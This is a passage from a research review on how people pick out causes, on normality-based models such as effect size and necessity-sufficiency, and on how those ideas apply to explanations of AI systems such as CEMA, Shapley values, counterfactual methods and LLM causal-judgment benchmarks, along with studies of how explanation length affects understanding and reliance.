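| Necessity and sufficiency, simplified | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Effect size, *s* = 0 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Effect size, *s* = 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

In the disjunctive game, the models differ on whether a cause's score depends on how common the other cause is. In the simplified necessity and sufficiency model, it does not. In the effect size model, green should score higher as blue becomes rarer, because more of the wins then depend on green. People's ratings shift slightly in that direction.

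In its general form, the effect size model calculates how much the outcome would change, on average across the imagined worlds, if someone intervened on the cause. It then multiplies this average by the standard deviation of the cause divided by that of the outcome. In Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's manipulation game, where a listener has to pick one thing to change, the average determines his chance of success. The multiplication lowers the score of a cause that rarely varies, even if changing it would often make a difference.

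Quillien and Lucas checked the model against nine earlier studies. In one, participants judged how much each state Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused his election victory. In others, participants judged how much blame or responsibility each member of a team deserved for the team's result. The model fitted all nine reasonably well, but so did a version with *s* set to 0, and the necessity and sufficiency model also did well overall. Most earlier research on causal judgment had used situations with only two causes, so Quillien and Lucas ran new experiments with three or more to tell the models apart.

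### A hundred versions of Joe's game

Morris and colleagues ran the most detailed test with two causes. They varied the chance of drawing each colour in steps of ten percentage points, which gave 100 combinations. The conjunctive game had 999 participants and the disjunctive game had 1,013. Each participant saw up to five combinations and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball had caused Joe to win. Each combination received about 50 ratings in each game.

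The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of several models. They had to adapt Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking because it orders causes without giving them numbers. In the conjunctive game, the simplified necessity and sufficiency model correlated with people's averages at .73. An older measure, which scores a cause by how much learning of it raises the probability of the outcome, did equally well. In the disjunctive game, that measure wrongly predicts that rarity strengthens a cause. The necessity and sufficiency model was clearly the best of those tested in that game, with a correlation of .64.

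A correlation of .73 means that the model accounts for about half of the variation between the 100 averages, and .64 means about two-fifths. Much of the unexplained variation came from conditions in which one of the draws was certain. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a green ball that Joe was sure to draw got a rating of 0.27, but the trend over the other conditions implied a rating between 0.41 and 0.44. When the blue ball was certain, green got 0.70 in the conjunctive game, although the trend implied at most 0.55.

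When blue was certain, the chance of green no longer affected green's rating, unless green was certain too. When green was certain, the chance of blue no longer affected that rating. The disjunctive game showed the same two patterns, but green's rating did not change suddenly when green became certain.

None of the models that Morris and colleagues tested captured all of this. In the conjunctive game, the simplified necessity and sufficiency formula correctly gives green a score of 1 when blue is certain, whatever the probability of green. But when green is certain, the formula reduces to the probability of blue, so it predicts the strongest supersession where people showed none.

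Morris and colleagues did not test the effect size model, and its formula does better here. With an even chance of blue and *s* at 0, green's score falls from 0.41 to 0.30 as its chance rises from 80% to 90%, and then approaches zero as green becomes certain. This sudden drop closely resembles the one in the ratings, and supersession disappears with it. In the disjunctive game, however, green's score under the formula should also approach zero as blue becomes certain. People's average rating in that condition was 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 to 0.70 that the trend implied.

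The jumps may occur because people treat anything certain as a background condition, like oxygen. That would not explain why they still gave certain events moderate ratings, or high ones when either ball was enough. The jumps may instead occur because people generally overweight the difference between almost certain and certain. Neither explanation accounts for why one ball's probability stops mattering when the other ball is certain.

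### The applicant with three flags

The applicant with a missed payment (5%), high debt (50%) and no collateral (95%) separates the models more clearly than Joe's game does.

Under Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking, the missed payment and the debt tie because they have the same best witness, the most normal world in which each makes a difference. In that world, the applicant has no missed payment and no debt but still lacks collateral. Its probability is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the actual world. The best witness for the lack of collateral is far less normal, because in it the applicant has collateral, and only one applicant in twenty does.

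In the effect size model, again with *s* = 0, changing the debt alters the decision 90.5% of the time and changing either of the other flags alters it half the time, as in the manipulation game. Half of applicants have high debt and half are refused, so the two standard deviations are equal and the debt's score stays at 0.905. The standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the refusal, so the missed payment scores 0.5 × 0.218/0.5 = 0.218. The lack of collateral gets the same score, because having collateral is as rare as missing a payment.

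The same methods can score a pair of flags. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, treat a pair as a single event that happens when both of its members happen, and call it a *plural cause*. High debt together with no collateral occurs in 47.5% of applications, always with a refusal, and its correlation with refusal is 0.951. The full set of scores for single flags and pairs is:

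| Cause | Necessity and sufficiency, *s* = 0 | Effect size, *s* = 0 | Effect size, *s* = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.327 |
| High debt | 0.475 | 0.905 | 0.465 |
| No collateral | 0.487 | 0.218 | 0.192 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.270 |
| Missed payment and no collateral | 0.095 | 0.223 | 0.334 |
| High debt and no collateral | 0.500 | 0.951 | 0.486 |

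The models therefore select different causes in the applicant's case. The effect size model ranks the debt first. The necessity and sufficiency model ranks the lack of collateral slightly higher, because no single flag was necessary and the score depends on how often each flag both occurs and would be enough.

Konuk and colleagues tested this structure with the same three probabilities, using boxes of balls instead of loans. Participants played ten rounds of a game in which they won by drawing coloured balls from at least two of three boxes. The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 5% from one box, 50% from another and 95% from the third. Participants then watched a player called John draw a coloured ball from all three, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that he had won because of each ball, each pair and all three together. The researchers recruited 400 people and analysed answers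 from 356.

Among the single balls, people rated the one from the 50% box highest, which was neither the rarest cause nor the most common. Ratings of the other two did not differ significantly. An earlier experiment by Quillien and Lucas had found the same order. Joe's game could not have shown this preference for the middle cause, because it had only two causes.

Of all the pairs, people rated the balls from the 50% and 95% boxes highest. This pair corresponds to high debt and no collateral, which is how most refusals come about. People could not have reached these ratings just by averaging their ratings of the single balls. They rated the 5% and 95% balls about equally, so averaging would have given about the same rating to the 50% ball paired with either one.

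The effect size model does not fully match people's ratings, since it ranks the pair from the 5% and 95% boxes second and people ranked it last. Konuk and colleagues conclude that both models predicted the ratings of pairs better than simple averaging did. But on one of their measures of fit, where a lower number is better, the effect size model was only barely better than averaging, at 4,692.1 compared with 4,692.9. The necessity and sufficiency model did better, at 4,674.4, although it was worse when single balls were included.

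People also rated pairs higher than single balls overall, by more than either model predicted. They may have valued a fuller account of what happened as well as of what mattered. Single balls got lower ratings when the questions about pairs came first, perhaps because they seemed incomplete by comparison.

If these results carry over to loans, people would think the best of the lender's three possible two-flag letters is the one that names the debt and the lack of collateral, and they would not mind that it omits the missed payment. But missing a payment breaks a rule, unlike drawing a ball in the experiment. This difference might lead people to rank the missed payment higher, and the experiment gives no way to estimate how much higher.

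### Mixed pairs and lost games

Konuk and colleagues' second experiment used four boxes. Two contained purple balls, and the chances of drawing one were 70% and 10%. The other two contained yellow balls, and the chances of drawing one were 20% and about 90%. Drawing two purple balls or two yellow balls won the game. The researchers analysed answers from 311 participants, who each saw four rounds and made 36 judgments.

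In one round, John drew all four coloured balls. The two rarer balls, one purple and one yellow, got the highest ratings among single causes. Yet people gave mixed-colour pairs an average rating of 4.90 out of 9, compared with 7.02 for pairs of one colour. The effect size model also favours some one-colour pairs, but it wrongly rates the likelier purple ball with the rarer yellow one above the two purple balls. The model measures only how well a pair tracks winning, while people also seem to care whether the pair forms one of the two ways to win. But they might simply prefer matching colours, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

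In another round, John drew both purple balls and one yellow ball, which didn't help him without its partner. Of the 311 participants, 260 gave the purple pair the highest possible rating. Adding the yellow ball to any explanation lowered its rating by more than the models predicted. So the general preference for pairs in the first experiment did not come from wanting explanations to mention as much as possible.

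Both models did worst on the rounds John lost. He loses if he misses at least one ball of each colour. When he misses all four, one miss of each colour would have been enough, so people should favour the more common misses as causes. Instead, they favoured the rarer ones. Both models' predictions correlated negatively with people's ratings, at −.38 for the effect size model and −.42 for the necessity and sufficiency model.

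Konuk and colleagues suggest that people judge a loss as if it required missing every ball, even though they know the rule. They compare this to how English speakers usually take "The boys didn't do their homework" to mean that none of the boys did it, though strictly it could mean that at least one didn't. When the researchers let the models represent losing this way in some of the imagined worlds, the correlations for that round rose to .82 and .87. They added this assumption to account for surprising data, so it still needs an independent test. Without it, both models did worse over the whole experiment than a baseline that gave every question the same answer, on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

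This matters for explaining a refusal, because a lender with three flags can state the same rule as refusing anyone with at least two or as approving anyone clear of at least two. Under the second wording, a refusal is like a lost game. If people then judged it as though all three flags had been needed, the effect size model with *s* at 0 would give the missed payment 0.68, the debt 0.16 and the lack of collateral 0.04. The change of wording would move the missed payment from joint last to first. This is still a prediction, because Konuk and colleagues varied whether John won or lost but kept the wording of the rule the same.

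Another difficulty is that the best value of *s*, the tendency to stay close to what happened, varies between experiments. Quillien and Lucas used a single value for all their experiments, to keep the model from being so flexible that it could fit any result. But the best value for the effect size model was 0.89 in Konuk and colleagues' first experiment and 0.21 in their second. If *s* describes a stable habit of imagination, it should not change so much between two games with coloured balls.

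The formulas also do not specify the mental steps people take when they choose a cause. Quillien and Lucas describe their model as sampling, but they do not claim that people run through hundreds of imagined games. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduces the Exogenous Sampler, a model that does specify these steps. In an experiment where causes made their effects more likely without guaranteeing them, and some causes acted through others, the Exogenous Sampler performed as well as the leading models, though all the models had shortcomings.

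## Using normality to choose causes in explanations of AI systems

A computer can choose a cause by running through hundreds of imagined alternatives, even though people may not do this. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to self-driving cars with a program called CEMA. CEMA selects causes by a procedure based on the effect size model, which scores a cause by how closely it correlates with the outcome across imagined worlds.

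### Replaying the traffic

In one test scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down. The self-driving car moves to the left lane, and its passenger asks why.

CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and uses the car's planning software to simulate 100 versions of what could have followed. In each version, the software samples a destination and a route for every other vehicle, based on how that vehicle has driven so far, and chooses the car's own manoeuvres. CEMA records whether the lane change happens and describes the other vehicles by yes/no features, such as whether they slow down, stop or drive more slowly than the car. It then fits a logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum of features. CEMA reports the features with the largest weights as the causes, using a template to put them into a sentence.

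CEMA has to calculate the car's purposes separately, because the destination is the same in every version and so cannot correlate with the lane change. It compares the car's average results (travel time, acceleration, collisions) in the versions with the lane change and those without it. Travel time differs most here, so CEMA tells the passenger that changing lanes will shorten the trip. If she asks why, it says that the other vehicle will be slower. If she asks again, it adds that that vehicle will slow down and turn right.

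*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) describes XAVI, an earlier system that first turned the planner's search into a network of probabilities linking routes, manoeuvres and results. CEMA needs only a program that can simulate what happens next, so it also suits systems for which nobody has built a causal model.

In all four test scenarios, the causes CEMA found agreed with explanations that the planner's designers had written. Raising the number of vehicles in the lane-change scenario to 20 produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant, but CEMA still found the main causes with far fewer than 100 simulations. But four scenarios are a small test, and the researchers coded each passenger's question by hand.

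Another of their tests bears directly on normality. They made the simulated drivers less and less predictable, moving from the planner's forecasts towards every option being equally likely, and the weights hardly changed. The researchers count this as robustness, and for an engineer with a poor forecasting model it is. It also suggests that the causes CEMA reports depend little on how usual the other drivers' behaviour was.

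How common a flag is should have some influence in the effect size model, because a cause's score depends on how often the cause varies. A logistic regression weight does not include that factor. If we fitted an unrestricted logistic regression to all the combinations of the lender's three flags, the weights would tend towards equality however common each flag was, because the rule treats the flags alike. The effect size model, with *s* at 0, gives the debt a much higher score than the other two flags. Many programs penalise large weights, which would make the regression weights depend to some extent on how common the flags are.

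Gyevnar and colleagues also asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged about 3.3, and the human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, which was not significant. When the survey did not highlight which explanations were CEMA's, the gap was 0.22 points and was significant. Respondents who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations reported slightly more trust than those who answered beforehand. However, they had read both human and CEMA explanations, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of CEMA's. The study also did not test a version of CEMA that chose causes differently, so people may have liked the plain wording rather than the choice of causes.

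### The purposes people look for

The same group later studied how people explain driving when no program is involved. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people animated clips drawn from 14 traffic scenarios. After each clip, participants described what a blue car did. They also explained why it did that rather than something else to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 of these answers, excluding the descriptions of what the car did.

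The raters preferred answers about purposes and influences to answers about changes, though the difference was small. The best predictor of an answer's rated quality was how much it seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of which question the writer had been answering. Whether the writer had believed that a person or a computer was driving made no difference. Even when participants only had to describe what happened, 38% of their answers contained phrases expressing purpose, such as "in order to".

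The fourth kind of answer may have received low ratings partly because of the question. Participants had to imagine a different scene, and some of their answers hardly explain anything, such as the remark that the car could have kept going and maybe hit the people walking.

Some of the clips contain an unusual event, such as a ball rolling out from behind a truck, but the researchers did not vary whether the same event was usual or unusual. The study therefore cannot show whether people prefer abnormal causes when they explain a vehicle's behavior. It does show that the preference for purposes, which need not be abnormal, extends to vehicles.

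### The comparison inside a Shapley value

CEMA's designers deliberately adopted a theory of causal selection, but other methods contain an assumption about what is normal that their users may never notice. One example is Shapley values, which *Explanation Shift* (2023) calls one of the most popular ways to explain machine-learning models. The calculation adds features in random order. Features not yet added still need values, which the program usually draws from a reference distribution.

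Suppose the lender uses all its applicants as the reference, and the applicant again has all three flags. Before any flag joins, the chance of refusal is 50%. If the missed payment joins first, it raises the chance to 97.5%, a difference of 47.5 percentage points. It adds 4.75 points if only the debt has joined before it, 47.5 if only the lack of collateral has, and nothing if it joins last. Averaged over the six possible orders, its contribution is

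(47.5 + 47.5 + 4.75 + 47.5 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 24.5 points.

The same calculation with other reference groups gives the following contributions, in percentage points:

| Reference group | Missed payment | High debt | No collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no flags | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| All applicants | 24.5 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Approved applicants | 49.1 | 46.8 | 4.1 |
| Refused applicants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
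| Homeowners in financial trouble | 2.0 | 23.4 | 24.5 |

In the last row, the lender compares her with people referred by a debt-advice charity. Of these, 95% have recently missed a payment, half have high debt, and only 5% lack collateral. The missed payment falls from first place to last, although the applicant and the lender's rule are the same. The contributions in each row add up to the difference between her 100% chance of refusal and the group's refusal rate. When she is compared with refused applicants, that difference is zero, and every flag gets zero.

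Programs also differ in how they draw the missing values. *Explanation Shift* distinguishes the theoretical Shapley value from its approximations. It uses one approximation for models built from decision trees and, for linear models, another that accounts for correlated features. In the table, the missing values come from any member of the group. If the program drew them only from members who match the applicant on the flags already fixed, it could not complete the third row, because no approved applicant has two flags.

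A Shapley value with a realistic reference group favours rare features, as people do when every cause was needed. In Joe's game, with green at 10% and blue at 90%, green gets 85.5 points and blue 5.5 when he needs both. When either colour is enough, each gets 4.5, so the method reproduces abnormal inflation but not abnormal deflation. The method also ranks the rarest flag first under the lender's rule, while participants in Konuk and colleagues' experiment gave the highest rating to the ball with a 50% chance. An applicant told the top-ranked feature will probably take it for "the reason", but a person given the same facts would sometimes have picked a different cause.

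### Plausible counterfactuals

Counterfactual methods use normality when they reject unrealistic answers. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) gives the example of telling an owner that a property needs 2.32 bedrooms to sell for more. One remedy is to use only feature values that occur in real cases. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) reviews several methods of this kind. Some return a similar case that had the other outcome, and some combine the features of two such cases. One method, FACE, links the cases in a graph and looks for a path through them to the desired outcome.

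The real cases in a data set rarely provide a short counterfactual explanation. Mark Keane and Barry Smyth, cited in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, found that in 95% of the data sets they examined, fewer than 1% of the counterfactuals differed from the original case in two features or fewer. Most methods therefore construct a new case and try to keep it realistic.

PIECE, the method in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020), uses normality explicitly. It looks for improbable feature values in an image and changes them to the values expected in the other class. The idea comes from research on how people imagine events turning out differently. For example, readers of Kahneman and Tversky's story about Mr Jones's car accident imagined him taking his usual route instead.

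The refused applicant would have to clear two of her three flags, and the three ways of doing so leave her in very different company:

| Flags cleared | Flag that remains | Share of approved applicants like this |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and debt | No collateral | 90.25% |
| Missed payment and no collateral | High debt | 4.75% |
| Debt and no collateral | Missed payment | 0.25% |

A method that looks for a common end point will choose the first row, and so will one that follows PIECE and changes whatever is unusual among approved applicants. This end point is also the world that is the best witness for both the missed payment and the debt under Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking. In this case, requiring plausibility restores the usual state of affairs, as people do with Mr Jones.

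But the plausible counterfactual does not match the pair that people choose as causes. It includes the missed payment and leaves out the collateral, while Konuk and colleagues' participants preferred the equivalent of the debt and the lack of collateral.

Plausibility matches people's choices no better when one cause is enough for the outcome. If the lender refused anyone with even one flag, an applicant with a missed payment and high debt would have to clear both to be approved. Plausibility could not favour either flag, but people would tend to name the debt. A method that learns what is normal from records also cannot identify a wrong that is common. In Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story, such a method would change the assistant's action, because assistants never take pens, while most people blame the professor.

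Besides rare events, people imagining counterfactuals also tend to change recent events and events that somebody could have controlled, according to *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022). The paper also reports that researchers disagree on what makes a counterfactual plausible. Some mean that it is probable, others that it stays close to what happened. The two criteria can conflict, and in the paper's own experiment, which used an abstract setting, people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) compared human and machine-made counterfactuals directly. People changed handwritten digits and doodles that a program had misclassified, and their versions differed from the machine's on measures of closeness and typicality.

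### Whose idea of normal

Each of these methods requires someone to decide what counts as normal. A program usually bases this on its training data, because that data is already available. For the lender, this means comparing the applicant with everyone who applied during some past period. With this comparison, Shapley values rank the missed payment first, as in the table above.

She might object that most of those people are nothing like her. Suppose she does seasonal work, and that 60% of seasonal workers have recently missed a payment, 20% have high debt and 95% lack collateral. When she is compared with them, her debt gets the most points, 16.9, followed by her missed payment with 15.9. A comparison with similar people may seem fairer to her, but it hides whatever the group has in common. Her lack of collateral gets only 1.9 points, even though 99.75% of the applicants the lender refuses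 lack it. If property is rare where she lives, a letter based on local norms would never mention the main requirement keeping her neighbours from borrowing.

Her own expectations may match neither group. If nearly all her friends own their homes, the collateral may be what surprises her and what she most wants explained. Expectations also influence whether she asks for an explanation, as Mittelstadt and colleagues note. A letter based on her expectations would inform her but might puzzle another applicant with the same file. The lender would also have to find out what she expects, and if she were mistaken about what is common, it could not correct her while relying on her view to choose the cause.

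The lender could judge normality by a rule instead of a frequency. Missing a payment breaks an agreement even if 60% of seasonal workers do it, so the missed payment would again rank first among the causes. This standard gives a clear answer only when one rule applies. If the lender's published policy also requires collateral, the applicant has broken two rules, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

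CEMA's simulations predict how drivers behave but do not represent how they should behave. Its features describe speed, acceleration and manoeuvres, so a driver who runs a red light would appear only as a vehicle that did not stop. Passengers, however, do think about rules. In one scenario, the passenger asks why the car did not stop to give way, and CEMA's explanation is that stopping would have increased the travel time. If she asks whether this could have caused a collision, the answer is that it would not have. Several participants commented that they would prefer a more cautious car. In the later study, people gave higher ratings to explanations that mentioned the road layout or traffic laws.

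### Whether language models choose the same causes

Language models now write some of these explanations, and developers may also let them select the causes. In *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024), Tekkesinoglu and Kunze instruct a language model to give explanations that are social, causal, selective and contrastive, as Miller recommends. They use abnormality as a criterion for selection, but equate it with deviant or high feature importance. Their program removes a feature from a picture and measures the feature's importance by the change in the label's probability. In their example, an image classifier labels a street scene "parking lot" with a probability of 52%, which falls to 17% without the cars. The cars therefore get the highest importance score, even though cars are normal in a parking lot.

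Researchers can test whether a language model prefers abnormal causes by default, using the stories psychologists wrote for people. *MoCa* did this in 2023 with 144 stories from 20 papers, asking 25 people for a yes/no answer to each. It counted a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of them said yes. GPT-4 agreed with people on 43.1% of the stories, the highest rate of any model tested. Always answering "no" would have matched people on 34.7%, and several models did little better.

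People were about 25 percentage points more likely to count an event as a cause if it was abnormal. Small models showed no such preference, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 showed a stronger one than people did. That model and ChatGPT also gave more weight to statistical norms, whereas people gave more weight to prescriptive ones. GPT-4 and the first version of Claude were closer to people here. These comparisons are rough, because the stories came from different experiments and differed in much besides the norm. One of the models, given a few examples, could identify factors such as the causal structure and the kind of norm with 85.5% accuracy, so the models' difficulty was not simply that they missed the relevant facts.

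Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, built a larger test called HCR-Bench. In one story, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets. Kate, who works in another department, notices but doesn't oil the machine either, and it breaks down. The question is whether Kate's failure to oil it caused the breakdown, and the answer scored as correct is yes. The researchers produced 163 of the 1,093 items by cleaning and extending an existing set, and GPT-4o wrote the other 930 by moving those stories to new settings.

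Without special instructions, the models gave the expected answer on 55% to 65% of the items, while always answering yes would have scored 53.8%. The two models designed to reason at length before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, did worst. Four people who tried 100 of the items averaged 65.75%. Human scores are low partly because only one answer to each question counts as correct, even where the original participants were almost evenly divided. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their developers have released several generations since, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

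Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a procedure to follow. The model lists the events and decides whether each was necessary, was sufficient, broke a norm or was intended. Fixed rules turn these judgments into an answer. For example, an event that was needed along with others counts as a cause if it broke a norm or someone intended it. With this procedure, GPT-4's score rose from 63.8% to 71.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 57.1% to 69.7%.

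Part of the gain may come from how the researchers built the test. They checked the generated items against the same rules, and every item's official answer agreed with the rules, so a model that follows them has an advantage. The older set of 187 questions is better evidence because its answers come from experiments on people. GPT-4 improved on these too, from 66.8% to 75.5%. However, the rules do not distinguish rare events from forbidden ones, and they contain nothing that corresponds to abnormal deflation. When either of two simultaneous events would have been enough to cause the outcome, the language model itself decides which bears more responsibility.

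Other recent tests concern the tasks that come before selection. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the data provided no evidence that a treatment worked, and all the models inferred that some of the treatments worked. A model with this tendency could cite a cause that does not exist, even if it is good at choosing among causes.

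Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four models problems in which two causes can produce one effect. Once the effect has occurred, a model that learns one cause was present should judge the other less likely. GPT-4o and Claude did so, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extends the comparison to more than 20 models, using the same kind of problem and human answers as a baseline. Because these problems only require judging how likely a cause is, they do not test backgrounding, which is a choice among known causes.

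## What short explanations do for the people who read them

A short explanation can help its readers in several ways, and helping in one way does not guarantee helping in another. Readers may prefer it to a longer one. They may understand the system better, or only feel that they do. If they are making decisions with an AI system's advice, they may get more of them right, in particular by not following the advice when it is wrong. Researchers have measured all of these effects, but seldom in the same experiment. They have also shortened explanations in different ways, by citing fewer causes, highlighting fewer words or explaining only one of the possible answers.

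### One cause or several

In 1993 the psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who had gained weight, felt tired and had an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms, while stopping exercise, glandular fever and a stomach virus would each explain one. Participants preferred pregnancy as an explanation to the other three causes combined.

People may have sensibly chosen the pregnancy because three unrelated ailments at once are unlikely, rather than because it was the simpler explanation. In 2007, Tania Lombrozo distinguished between these possibilities by using invented diseases, so that participants had no prior beliefs about them. One disease would explain both of a patient's symptoms, while two other diseases would each explain a different one. Participants also learned how common the diseases were. Suppose, for illustration, that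 the first disease affects one patient in 1,000 and each of the others affects one in 20, independently. About one patient in 400 then has both of the others, so the two-disease explanation is two and a half times as likely as the single disease.

Lombrozo found that people preferred the two-disease explanation only when the odds disproportionately favoured it. Those who committed themselves to an unlikely single disease could also overestimate how common it was. But people gave up their preference for a single disease when the information plainly supported the more complex explanation.

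The preference for simpler explanations also appears early in life. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* gives the example of two sick plants, one that has had too little sun and one that has had too little water. Both are growing in soil of an unusual colour. The soil would explain both illnesses with one cause instead of two, and children as well as adults tend to prefer the simpler explanation.

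The number of causes in an explanation is an imperfect measure of its simplicity. Pacer and Lombrozo later compared it with the number of causes the explanation leaves unexplained, and found that people's preferences followed the second. Suppose the refused applicant missed a payment and ran up debts because she had lost her job. Adding the job loss makes the explanation longer, but it reduces the unexplained causes from two to one. The longer explanation is therefore simpler by this second measure, but a program that only minimises the number of features would not choose it.

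Participants in these experiments had to work out which diseases the patient had, so every extra disease was an extra guess. The results therefore do not show that people like hearing about fewer causes when the causes are already known. A lender that leaves the debt out of its letter knows about the debt from the applicant's file. In Hilton's terms, Lombrozo's participants were discounting causes, while the lender is backgrounding one. The closest evidence on known causes suggests the opposite preference. When Konuk and colleagues let people watch all three balls come out of their boxes, people rated pairs of causes higher than single ones.

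Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues had people rate everyday explanations taken from the internet, and found that they preferred the ones that cited more causes. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes this preference as less surprising if an explanation is also an argument, since several arguments may make a stronger case than one. An applicant who suspects that the lender treated her unfairly is judging an argument, and may find a letter with one reason unconvincing. Benjamin Rottman and Frank Keil found that people give more importance to the parts of an explanation that the explainer elaborates on, so a short explanation that mentions a cause only in passing may make it look minor when it was not.

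### Fuller explanations and better understanding

In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied understanding instead of liking, using a program that recommends music. They varied the soundness and completeness of its explanations. *Soundness* is how truthfully an explanation describes the parts of the system it covers, a kind of faithfulness. *Completeness* here is how much of the whole system an explanation describes, not just how much of what contributed to one recommendation. An explanation can be sound but incomplete, like a letter that correctly mentions one flag, or complete but unsound, if it covers every part of the system but oversimplifies each one.

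The researchers then examined participants' *mental models*, their ideas of how the recommender worked. Completeness mattered more than soundness. Adding certain kinds of information improved the mental models, and participants also found the fuller explanations more worth the effort of reading, which surprised the researchers. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. Shortening an explanation by leaving things out therefore hurt understanding, while shortening it by oversimplifying hurt trust. The study was small, so its results justify caution about short explanations but do not establish how much harm they do.

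Kulesza's later advice to designers includes both "be complete" and "don't overwhelm". The two conflict when a system has more parts than anyone will read about, such as a recommender that weighs hundreds of features. They don't conflict for the lender's rule, since a letter can give all three flags and the threshold in a couple of sentences. Where they do conflict, the finding about effort suggests that a designer should consider what the reader would learn from each addition before considering its length, because participants put up with longer explanations when the extra information was useful to them.

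### Greying out the words that don't matter

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, took up Miller's point that people select explanations and built a system that does the same. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model helped them by predicting the answer and highlighting up to ten different words behind its prediction, with blue for words that counted towards a positive review and red for a negative one. The researchers trained the model on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. It was right 85.2% of the time.

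Some of the highlighted words, such as "this" and "to", had influenced the prediction but would mean nothing to a human judge. The selective version greyed these out. To choose them, the researchers asked people what they considered relevant in ten sample reviews, then trained a small model to predict the same judgment for words in new reviews. The greyed words stayed visible, so the explanation drew attention to fewer words without removing any.

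The first study had 118 participants, and those in the selective groups judged for themselves which words were relevant. One group picked relevant words freely, and another agreed or disagreed with the words the AI had highlighted. The second study, with 161 participants, used the judgments of the earlier participants who had reviewed the AI's highlights instead of collecting new ones. The table compares selective explanations with ordinary ones. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong predictions that people accepted.

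| Measure | Study 1, own judgments | Study 2, others' judgments, random reviews | Study 2, others' judgments, same reviews as Study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant change | Rose from 74.6% to 81.8% | No significant change |
| Over-reliance | No significant change | Fell from 44.4% to 31.5% | No significant change |
| Feeling of understanding the AI | Higher, though borderline for free choice | Higher | Higher |
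| Perceived usefulness | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Perceived workload | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |

People felt that they understood the AI better in every comparison, even when their decisions did not improve, so that feeling is a poor sign of whether an explanation helps. It also differs from the mental models that Kulesza and colleagues studied, because Lai and colleagues asked participants whether they understood the AI well but did not test their understanding. Perceived usefulness rose only when people had supplied their own judgments, and Lai and colleagues suggest that having a say in the explanations made people like the system more.

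The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from rejecting bad advice. People accepted about 94% of the correct predictions with ordinary explanations and 95% with selective ones (calculated from the published averages), while over-reliance fell by much more. Half of the predictions participants saw were wrong, because the researchers deliberately included more mistakes than the system normally makes. If people behaved the same way with the system's usual mix of right and wrong predictions, accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%, a gain of three percentage points instead of seven.

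It is less clear why this worked. In reviews that the AI got wrong, greying out raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The words that misled the AI were often words that people considered irrelevant, so greying them out exposed its mistakes. The selection added human knowledge about film reviews, so it is hard to say whether brevity contributed anything. A comparison group with the same number of words greyed out at random would have helped to separate the two effects.

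The explanations depended on the quality of that human knowledge. People who picked words freely named about 11 each, nearly all of them positive, while those who reviewed the AI's highlights approved about 52. With so few examples to learn from, the first group's model often greyed out useful words such as "best". Lai and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the accuracy results in Study 1, because everyone judged the same 20 reviews and mistakes were concentrated in two of them.

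The researchers chose words for relevance, but they describe two other possible aims for selection. One is to show features that would surprise the reader, which would suit an engineer looking for faults. The other is to show features the reader can change, which would suit a refused loan applicant. They tested neither aim, so their experiments don't show whether choosing abnormal causes, as people do, would have helped the participants decide.

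### When the advice is wrong

A short explanation that supports only the AI's preferred answer may make people follow the AI more closely. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, tested this with a simulated stock market. Participants received three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 days. Each day, an AI used a price chart to estimate the probabilities that the price would rise, fall or stay about the same. For each outcome, the researchers could show a picture of the parts of the chart that favoured it and two sentences supporting it, for a total of nine explanations.

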